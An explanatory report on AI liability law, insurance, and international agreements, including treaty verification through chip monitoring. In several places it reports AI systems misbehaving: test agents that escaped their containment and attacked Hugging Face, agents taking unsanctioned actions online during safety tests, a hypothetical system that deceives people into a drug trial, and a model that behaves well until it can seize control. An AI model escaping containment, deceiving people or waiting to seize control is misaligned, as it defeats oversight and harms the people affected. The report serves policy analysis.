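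European data protection law requires a legal ground for using personal data. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% under the AI Act for providers of general-purpose models. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT was offline in Italy for about four weeks while OpenAI added privacy notices and other safeguards. In 2025 the same authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million for using personal data without a proper legal ground and failing to keep children off the service.

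Consumer protection law forbids companies from misleading their customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. Under a settlement that the FTC finalised in 2025, the company had to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers.

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. A Florida mother sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case proceed and treated the app as a product, at least for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this and several similar cases, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

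The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, the FTC has also been able to enforce platforms' duty to remove such images. But the act doesn't punish a developer merely for building a model that can make them.

All these laws pass the four tests for a binding rule, but none requires a developer to find out, before release, whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

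### The states' suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Seven of the eight are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

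The states have good reason to rely on consumer protection law. A bereaved family has to prove that ChatGPT caused a death to win damages, but a state can usually win penalties by showing that OpenAI misled the public about safety. Because ChatGPT has so many users, penalties for each violation can add up quickly. The approach has also worked before. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

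OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In court it could argue that its statements about safety were too general to mislead anyone, that a chatbot's answers are protected speech, or that users were responsible for what they did. It already used a version of the last argument when the parents of a 16-year-old sued after his suicide, answering that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use.

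The eight cases are at an early stage, and no court appeared to have ruled on the claims by early December. California's November 2026 suit is about how OpenAI secured and monitored its models during testing, which is closer to what the frontier laws address.

### The suit to stop frontier development

On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets plaintiffs rely on violations of other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement and the development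 of AGI or superintelligence among the five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful.

The plaintiffs rely heavily on what the companies have done and said. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the attack on Hugging Face and adds later incidents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes the companies' leaders, among them Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%.

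Such statements make it hard for the companies to claim that nobody could have foreseen a disaster, but they don't show that training the next model breaks any existing law. Although no defendant had filed a response by November 13, several defences are easy to predict. The companies could argue that the plaintiffs haven't lost money or property, as California's Unfair Competition Law requires of private plaintiffs. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this condition by diverting staff time to fight the practice it is challenging, which should help these plaintiffs. Judges can also decline cases under this law when they would have to settle complex questions of economic policy, and they may not use it to forbid what the legislature has clearly permitted.

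The defendants will probably cite SB 53 on that last point, since it lets companies develop frontier models if they publish safety plans and report incidents. The plaintiffs could answer that requiring a company to disclose a danger isn't the same as permitting it. Even so, a single state judge is unlikely to use such a general statute to halt most of the American frontier industry. A narrower order, such as one against testing hacking agents without proper isolation, would be easier to justify and enforce.

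### Why negligence is hard to prove

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm for which the law gives compensation. The Senate negotiators' proposal would add a federal duty of care. Hugging Face would have a difficult case against OpenAI, even though OpenAI admitted that its models had carried out the attack.

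CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study sponsored by the non-profit Fathom, reports that OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test and that the models escaped through an unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them.

Hugging Face would have to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. OpenAI could reply that nobody can fix an unknown flaw, and Hugging Face could answer that a dangerous test needs more than one barrier. Hugging Face couldn't simply argue that OpenAI should not have built the models, because, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, American courts don't count that as a reasonable precaution. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that courts ask what is reasonable rather than what is common, so a published voluntary standard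 may count against a company that ignored it, even if its rivals ignored it too.

Foreseeability is the next obstacle, because the law generally limits liability to the kinds of harm a reasonable person could have expected. The defence that a harm was unforeseeable gets weaker with every incident. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. After that report, a developer whose agent escapes in 2027 will struggle to argue that the escape was unforeseeable.

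Hugging Face might still recover little, because it had no contract with OpenAI, the models touched no customer data, and American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when the losses are purely financial. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its study.

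The cause of a harm is harder to prove when several companies are involved. Suppose a clinic uses a scheduling agent that a start-up built on a large developer's model, and the agent cancels an urgent appointment. The fault could lie in the model, the start-up's instructions, a faulty calendar tool or the clinic's decision not to check. The developer may have the only detailed logs, and the same model may behave properly when an expert repeats the request. Contracts then shift much of the cost to the companies that build on or use the model. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. This limit doesn't bind an injured patient, but it could leave the clinic or the start-up to pay most of the damages.

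### Strict liability and the European directives

Under *strict liability*, a defendant must pay for harm it caused even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI with blasting dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which American courts treat as "abnormally dangerous". To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and remain very risky even with reasonable care. Courts might therefore apply strict liability to training a frontier model, which is uncommon, but not to asking a chatbot for help, which is common.

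Under strict liability, a plaintiff would not have to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, but would still have to show what caused the harm and who was responsible. Product liability is often less strict than people assume. In many American states, a plaintiff who challenges a product's design has to show that a safer design was feasible, which brings back much of the argument over reasonable care.

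In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to ease the burden of proof for claimants. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. These claims therefore still fall under national negligence law, which differs between member states.

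The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024. The new version treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Without having to prove negligence, a person can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Courts can order disclosure of evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

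These rules would make the clinic patient's case much easier if the missed appointment led to an injury. They wouldn't help someone whose loss is purely financial, or Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian professor of private law whom CSIS quotes, believes the reform keeps the limits that made the 1985 directive largely ineffective. The presumptions may make the reform more effective than he expects, but it will take years to see how courts use them.

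### A catastrophe nobody could compensate

Even under perfect liability law, a company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover. Suppose these total A, and the company's actions create a probability p of a loss L. If L is larger than A, the company's expected liability is pA, while the expected harm is pL.

If a company able to pay $50 billion runs a 1-in-100,000 risk of causing a $1 trillion loss, the expected harm is $10 million, but the company's expected liability is only $500,000. The company would therefore have no financial reason to spend $1 million on a precaution that removed the whole risk, even though it would be worth ten times its cost. If the disaster killed most people or destroyed the legal system, the company would pay nothing.

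*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes collecting the missing money earlier through *punitive damages*, which a court adds to ordinary compensation. A court would award them after a smaller accident showed that the system could have caused a catastrophe. In the paper's example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, so it adds the expected cost of $2 billion to the award.

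For a company to expect to pay the full cost in advance, the award must also reflect how rarely such accidents happen. If q is the probability of the smaller accident, the added damages are:

pL/q

With the earlier figures, pL is $10 million. If the related accident has a 1% chance of happening, the court would add $1 billion when it does.

| Chance of the smaller accident | Added damages | Expected payment |
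|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million | $10 million |
| 1% | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $10 million |
| 0.01% | $100 billion | $10 million |

The amount in the last row is more than the company in the example could pay, so the original problem returns. The scheme works only if smaller accidents of the same kind as the catastrophes are fairly common. Weil accepts this limit. If a model behaved well until it could seize control of something important, courts would have no earlier accident to punish.

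A company could also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk, for example by training a model to avoid visible mistakes. Weil would therefore allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. This limit is sensible, but it gives a jury another difficult question.

American law would have to change too. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that such awards would give companies a very noisy signal about which precautions to take. A jury that put p at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000 would multiply the award by ten, and no existing method could reliably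 determine which figure was right.

Weil answers that regulators have to estimate the same risks, if only implicitly, when they decide how strict to be. A jury would at least have an actual failure to study. He also argues that regulation mostly makes companies adopt known safety practices, while strict liability rewards them for discovering new ones. This is an advantage in a field where nobody knows how to make very capable systems safe.

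Other scholars want liability to play a smaller part. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) treats it as a supplement to regulation. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) goes further and calls liability "actively perverse" in some respects, at a time when society depends on developers to discover the risks. A developer that investigates a danger may create documents that a plaintiff later uses against it, so its lawyers may prefer that it not investigate. A legal duty to test, with outside evaluators, would remove that option.

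### Compulsory insurance, and what insurers exclude

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that increase with a model's dangerous abilities. Before deploying a model, a developer would have to persuade an insurer that the model was safe enough to cover, or persuade investors to put up the money instead. Insurers would in effect run a private licensing system. Unlike punitive damages, premiums would cost the developer money before anyone was hurt.

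Insurers are moving to exclude AI from business liability cover. A standard exclusion for generative AI in general business liability policies became available in January 2026, and more than 60 American insurers have filed to use AI exclusions. State regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests by April, according to a news report that CSIS cites. W.R. Berkley's wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely alleges that AI was used. Some insurers may never use the exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to.

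In a 2025 report, the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, compared 14 AI risks across eight kinds of business insurance policy. Standard policies excluded the risk in 90 of the 112 combinations. The main exceptions were physical injury and property damage, privacy breaches, and discrimination in hiring. Specialist insurers sell AI policies, but they cover each customer for at most $25 million to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its settlement with authors.

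Insurers have trouble pricing AI coverage because known losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed after its chatbot misled a passenger to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. They also can't easily see how a customer uses AI. Most importantly, insurance normally depends on few customers having losses at the same time. Thousands of customers may rely on the same model, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once.

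Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list remote risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the size of existing policies supports the warning. If Congress required $10 billion of cover now, it would probably, in effect, ban any developer that couldn't insure itself.

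Nuclear insurance is one model for providing more cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor operator carries private insurance, and all operators contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. Congress can decide how to pay for any remaining costs. A 2026 report by insurers and AI researchers suggests a similar arrangement for AI, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to divide the excess among rival developers by how risky each one is, which would give them a reason to watch one another.

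Weil opposes copying Price-Anderson because it limits what operators have to pay. He argues that engineers know how to make reactors safe but nobody knows how to do this for frontier AI, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. The limit matters a great deal if the aim is to make companies more careful, since they pay nothing for harm above it, but less if the main aim is to compensate victims. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a premium based on its risk. That would preserve the incentive to be careful, provided officials could estimate the risk.

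Insurers also have a mixed record as safety regulators. American fire insurers founded the organisation that still writes model fire codes. But research by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, cited by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed on price, imposed shallow security requirements and routinely reimbursed ransom payments. AI insurers could repeat those mistakes unless they can inspect customers' systems and learn about incidents elsewhere.

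Connecticut will test one way to provide that information. From July 2027, the state can license up to five private organisations to check AI products, and a company that passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues. A bill in Ohio would go further by requiring courts to presume that a verified company isn't liable, unless the plaintiff has clear and convincing evidence of misconduct or concealment. Connecticut's version is safer because it lets a court decide that the check was inadequate.

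Insurance can't cover human extinction, however the state arranges it, and a court can't punish a company for an accident that destroys the court system. Defenders of liability reply that the expectation of paying changes a company's behaviour, and that a legislature can create this expectation years before the first case. That reply is persuasive for dangers with warning signs and for companies within reach of the courts. Weil himself accepts that liability alone can't stop a developer from moving to a country with weaker rules. He suggests a treaty under which the United States, China and others would enforce one another's court judgments, but concedes that it may not be feasible.

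## Agreements between states and how compliance could be checked

No treaty limits AI development, and Weil's proposed treaty on court judgments doesn't exist either. Governments have produced a human rights convention that is not yet in force, two United Nations bodies that can't give orders, several summit declarations, and a promise by the United States and China to keep talking. A treaty binds states rather than companies, so even a strict one would affect OpenAI or DeepSeek only through national law.

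### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature. It describes the convention as the first legally binding treaty of its kind. By late October 2026, 21 parties had signed it, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China, and only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

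According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention takes effect about three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU isn't a member, so at least three of the next four ratifications must come from member countries. If all four arrived before the end of December 2026, the convention would take effect on April 1, 2027.

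The Council of Europe's convention on AI would change little for frontier developers. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they can choose how to apply this to private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to companies directly, while the EU will rely on the AI Act. The convention excludes national defence, lets parties exempt national security activities, and exempts most research on systems not yet in use, so a military laboratory could train an AGI without breaching it.

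A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created the two UN bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, according to the United Nations (2026). The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026 but lost by 117 votes to 2. In its preliminary report in July, the panel warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Bengio says in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

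The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for all 193 UN members, along with companies, academics and campaigners. It first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. Safety was one of its four themes, alongside opportunities, unequal access and human rights. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the meeting called for an inclusive global governance system. The Dialogue has no power to create one. According to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, the Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, with a new report from the panel.

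Summit declarations don't bind anyone. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to write safety frameworks. Several American states have since made such frameworks compulsory. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in 2025, and the New Delhi declaration of February 2026 was also voluntary.

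### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

American and Chinese companies build nearly all the leading models, so an agreement between their governments would matter more than any declaration signed by a hundred other countries. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents.

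The White House didn't define what counts as an incident for the US-China incident channel (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Still, a hotline can be useful even without sanctions. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank during a test, a quick call could stop Beijing from mistaking the break-in for an attack by the US government.

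The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him describing the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering any "major military operation". The second wording is much narrower, since it would leave out a drone's choice of a single target. Bessent mentioned no inspections and no penalty for a breach.

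The November talks were also meant to cover shared methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods would be a modest but practical start, because two governments can't agree on a limit if they measure danger differently. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

A formal treaty still looks unlikely under the current US administration. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. China is more enthusiastic about international rules, at least in public, and Asia Times reports that it announced AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. An American president who wanted a treaty would need 67 Senate votes to ratify it.

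### Why two countries might race when both would rather not

Suppose the United States and China each choose between holding back and racing to build AGI. The table gives the value of each outcome, first to the United States and then to China, where w is the value of winning alone.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, w |
| **United States races** | w, 0 | 1, 1 |

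Both countries prefer joint restraint to a race, but each fears being the only one to hold back. If winning alone is worth 4, more than joint restraint, each country does better by racing no matter what the other does. Both therefore race, and each gets 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If winning alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner could lose control of what it built, each country would hold back if it trusted the other enough. If the other country holds back with probability p, restraint is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above 50%. A hotline and regular meetings could help, since the problem is mostly one of trust.

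When winning is worth more than joint restraint, trust isn't enough and the countries need inspections. Let d be the probability that a country discovers its rival's secret project in time to catch up, which leaves both with 1. Cheating is then worth less than restraint if:

d > (w − 3)/(w − 1)

With w = 4, a one-in-three chance of discovery is enough. If w is 10 because AGI would give the winner a lasting advantage over every other country, the chance has to be above 78%. These numbers are invented, but in general, the more a government expects to gain from AGI, the better the inspections have to be. A scientific panel without any power could therefore help. If it convinced both governments that nobody knows how to control AGI, w would fall, and fairly weak inspections might be enough.

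### Five proposals

In May 2025 a group of experts led by Jerome Glenn, who studies the future of technology, published *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. They wrote it for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of the assembly's former presidents. The report recommends a special session of the assembly, an observatory to warn of progress towards AGI, a certification system for safe AGI, a framework convention, and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency.

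In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders suggested an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Projects above some level of capability or computing power would have to accept inspections, audits and safety standards. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said a few weeks later that he liked the idea.

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops large training runs and the most dangerous research until developers can proceed safely. People could keep using existing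 AI products.

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a few things AI must never do, such as control nuclear weapons or copy itself without permission.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on threats instead of a treaty. The paper, co-written by Google's former chief executive and Meta's current AI chief, predicts that states will sabotage any rival AI project that seems about to give one country dominance. It calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

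| Proposal | What it forbids | Who inspects | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 report for the UN | Nothing yet; a later convention would decide | Possibly a UN agency | Left to the convention |
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | Large projects that fail safety standards | International inspectors | Under the nuclear model, referral to the UN Security Council |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10^24 operations, and research towards superintelligence | A technical body run by the coalition, helped by national intelligence | Sanctions, then sabotage or, as a last resort, force |
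| Red lines | Specific uses and behaviours | Left to governments | Left to governments |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | A bid for dominance through AI | Each state's spies | Sabotage, from hacking to attacks on data centres |

The report for the UN and the red lines are easier to sign because they leave the hardest clauses for later. A government can also accept red lines without slowing its companies down. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is already a rough example of one. But an inspector can't easily tell from outside whether a person or a program approves a missile launch, and the deadline the signatories set is less than a month away.

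MIRI's limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's, so it would stop the training of new frontier models. People who think the next generation could be uncontrollable have a good reason to want that, but it would also mean giving up any large medical and economic benefits from better models for years, with no fixed end date. The draft would also restrict research, including the publication of some ideas. Those rules would be much harder to enforce than limits on the use of chips, and would restrict scientists much more.

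Deterrence by sabotage requires no agreement, and Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that something like it already exists, because major powers can hack or bomb a data centre. But each side has to know when to act. A missile launch is obvious within minutes, whereas a model could become dangerous through a change in training that satellites cannot detect. A government could attack too late to prevent the danger, or so early that it starts a war over an ordinary product. If the model's weights are backed up elsewhere, destroying a data centre only delays the project. Sabotage therefore needs much the same information as checking compliance with a treaty, but the target has a strong incentive to hide it.

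### Why inspectors would start with chips

Ideas and code are easy to hide, but a large training run needs many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. An H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in training. To do 10^26 operations in 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds), a developer would need:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

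With cooling and other equipment, these would use around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. A run of 10^24 operations, MIRI's limit, would need only about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building, so a strict limit is much harder to verify than a loose one. MIRI's draft would therefore require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach MIRI's limit.

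| Step | Does it work today? | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Yes for most new chips, poorly for those already sold | Smuggled chips, and chips from factories closed to inspectors |
| Locating chips | Yes for many recent chips, if the owner cooperates | Chips kept offline |
| Inspecting data centres | Yes, if the state lets inspectors in | Small sites that nobody has declared |
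| Checking what was run | Only partly; reliable methods need new hardware | Anything run on unmonitored chips |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Yes, but unpredictably | Small, loyal teams |

### Counting and locating them

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory the chips need, so inspectors could record serial numbers at a handful of sites. They would also need access to Chinese factories, or the number of uncounted chips would grow every year.

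Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its central estimate of 140,000 is nearly five times the number in the hypothetical 100-day run, although chips scattered among many buyers would be hard to use for a single model.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the location to a region, which is enough to detect that a chip sold to Malaysia is now in China. Many recent chips can support these checks with a software update. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exporters to build in some form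 of location check. An owner can defeat the check by disconnecting the chip, but if a thousand chips stopped responding at the same time, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

### Inspecting sites and checking what ran on them

Satellites can already spot the largest data centres from their power lines, cooling equipment and heat. A medium-sized site that uses 40 megawatts could be mistaken for a factory, however, because many factories use that much power. Inspectors could compare serial numbers with the register, seal unused equipment and install cameras. None of this requires new technology, but American and Chinese companies would each have to admit inspectors whom the other country trusts.

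A hall full of registered chips could be serving customers or training a forbidden model. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described a way to tell the difference:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of its training runs, including the data, the code and copies of the model at several stages.
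3. Inspectors pick chips at random and ask the developer to match each fingerprint to a declared run.
4. They then repeat a short part of that run to see whether it produces the next recorded stage.

Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If 1% of the chips in a country were part of an illegal run, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. But step 1 works only if the owner can't alter the fingerprint, and the owner may be a government with excellent engineers and physical possession of the chip. Current chips have some security features, but their makers did not design them to withstand tampering by such an owner. Step 4 also exposes the developer's most valuable secrets, so both sides would have to trust the building and the computers the inspectors use to repeat the run.

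In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest several overlapping verification methods, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and interviews with staff. They conclude that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale development this way, but that many of the devices still have to be built and tested against attack. Replacing most of the world's chips with more secure ones would take years. Separate devices might be quicker to deploy because technicians could attach them to existing machines.

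In the meantime, inspectors could use a cruder method, which is to limit the cables between small groups of chips. Conventional training needs very fast connections among thousands of chips, whereas a model can answer customers' questions on a small group of them. Limiting the cables would therefore make a large training run very slow without affecting ordinary service much. This works less well against reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time generating answers, just as it does for customers. The method is losing value because reinforcement learning has become a large part of frontier training.

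### Whistleblowers, spies and the hidden project

A secret project needs people as well as chips, so a treaty could protect and reward employees who report a breach, and let inspectors interview staff privately. People have exposed several secret nuclear programmes. In 1986 the technician Mordechai Vanunu gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's programme, and in 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz.

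The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a programme to make them that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments didn't learn the programme's true size until a senior scientist defected in 1989. The treaty had no inspections, so the case is stronger evidence against relying on intelligence alone than against using it to supplement inspections.

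Using several methods together could raise the chance of discovery considerably. If chip records, site inspections and human sources each had a 50% chance of exposing a hidden project, and their failures were independent, the combined chance would be:

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

That would be enough for a country that valued winning at 10 in the earlier example. In practice, failures won't be fully independent, because a state that builds an underground data centre will probably also isolate its staff and buy its chips through front companies.

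A hidden project could also reduce the number of chips it needs by starting from a strong open-weight model, for which most of the training has already been done, or by using the latest algorithms, which need less compute each year to reach a given capability. A treaty that relied on a fixed chip limit would therefore weaken over time, even with perfect inspections. Its members would have to lower the limit regularly, restrict some research and the publication of weights, or accept that the treaty would work only for a time. MIRI's draft would restrict research, though MIRI acknowledges that new development methods could still make the treaty less effective.

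### What chip export law does now

Export controls on chips are the main enforceable limit on how much computing power one country can get from another. The United States imposes them on its own companies and on foreign ones that handle American technology, so they are not an agreement between states. China's government has not consented to them and doesn't report how it uses the chips it has.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's H200, which he described as the company's second-tier chip, is still the most advanced one China can buy with a licence. He said Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to build their own chips. Companies could also avoid the controls by renting chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super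 Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the Commerce Department's November rule as a way to close that route.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule, which took effect on November 19, requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold.

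At the same 40% efficiency, 760 such chips would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Under the rule, Chinese companies can therefore rent enough computing power for research and modest models, but would find it hard to rent enough for a frontier model. Data centres linked to work as a unit are counted together, so an operator can't avoid the rule simply by splitting one site into two. A Chinese company could still try to rent a little from each of several unconnected operators.

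The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that middlemen there pass chips on to China. Many American-owned buyers are exempt. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule formally repeals most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide chip licensing scheme that the Trump administration had never enforced.

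These controls could help or hinder a future treaty. They make exporters record who has which chips, information that inspectors would need, and they give Washington something to offer in return for inspections. But they also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further restrictions will only speed this up. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to count chips in factories that the United States and its allies have no influence over. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, which would leave time to negotiate, but American officials have an interest in saying so.

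### How well the nuclear comparison holds up

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is the usual model for an AI inspectorate because it has worked better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Rivals who deeply distrusted each other still accepted inspections. For example, a 2010 treaty let American and Russian inspectors visit each other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year.

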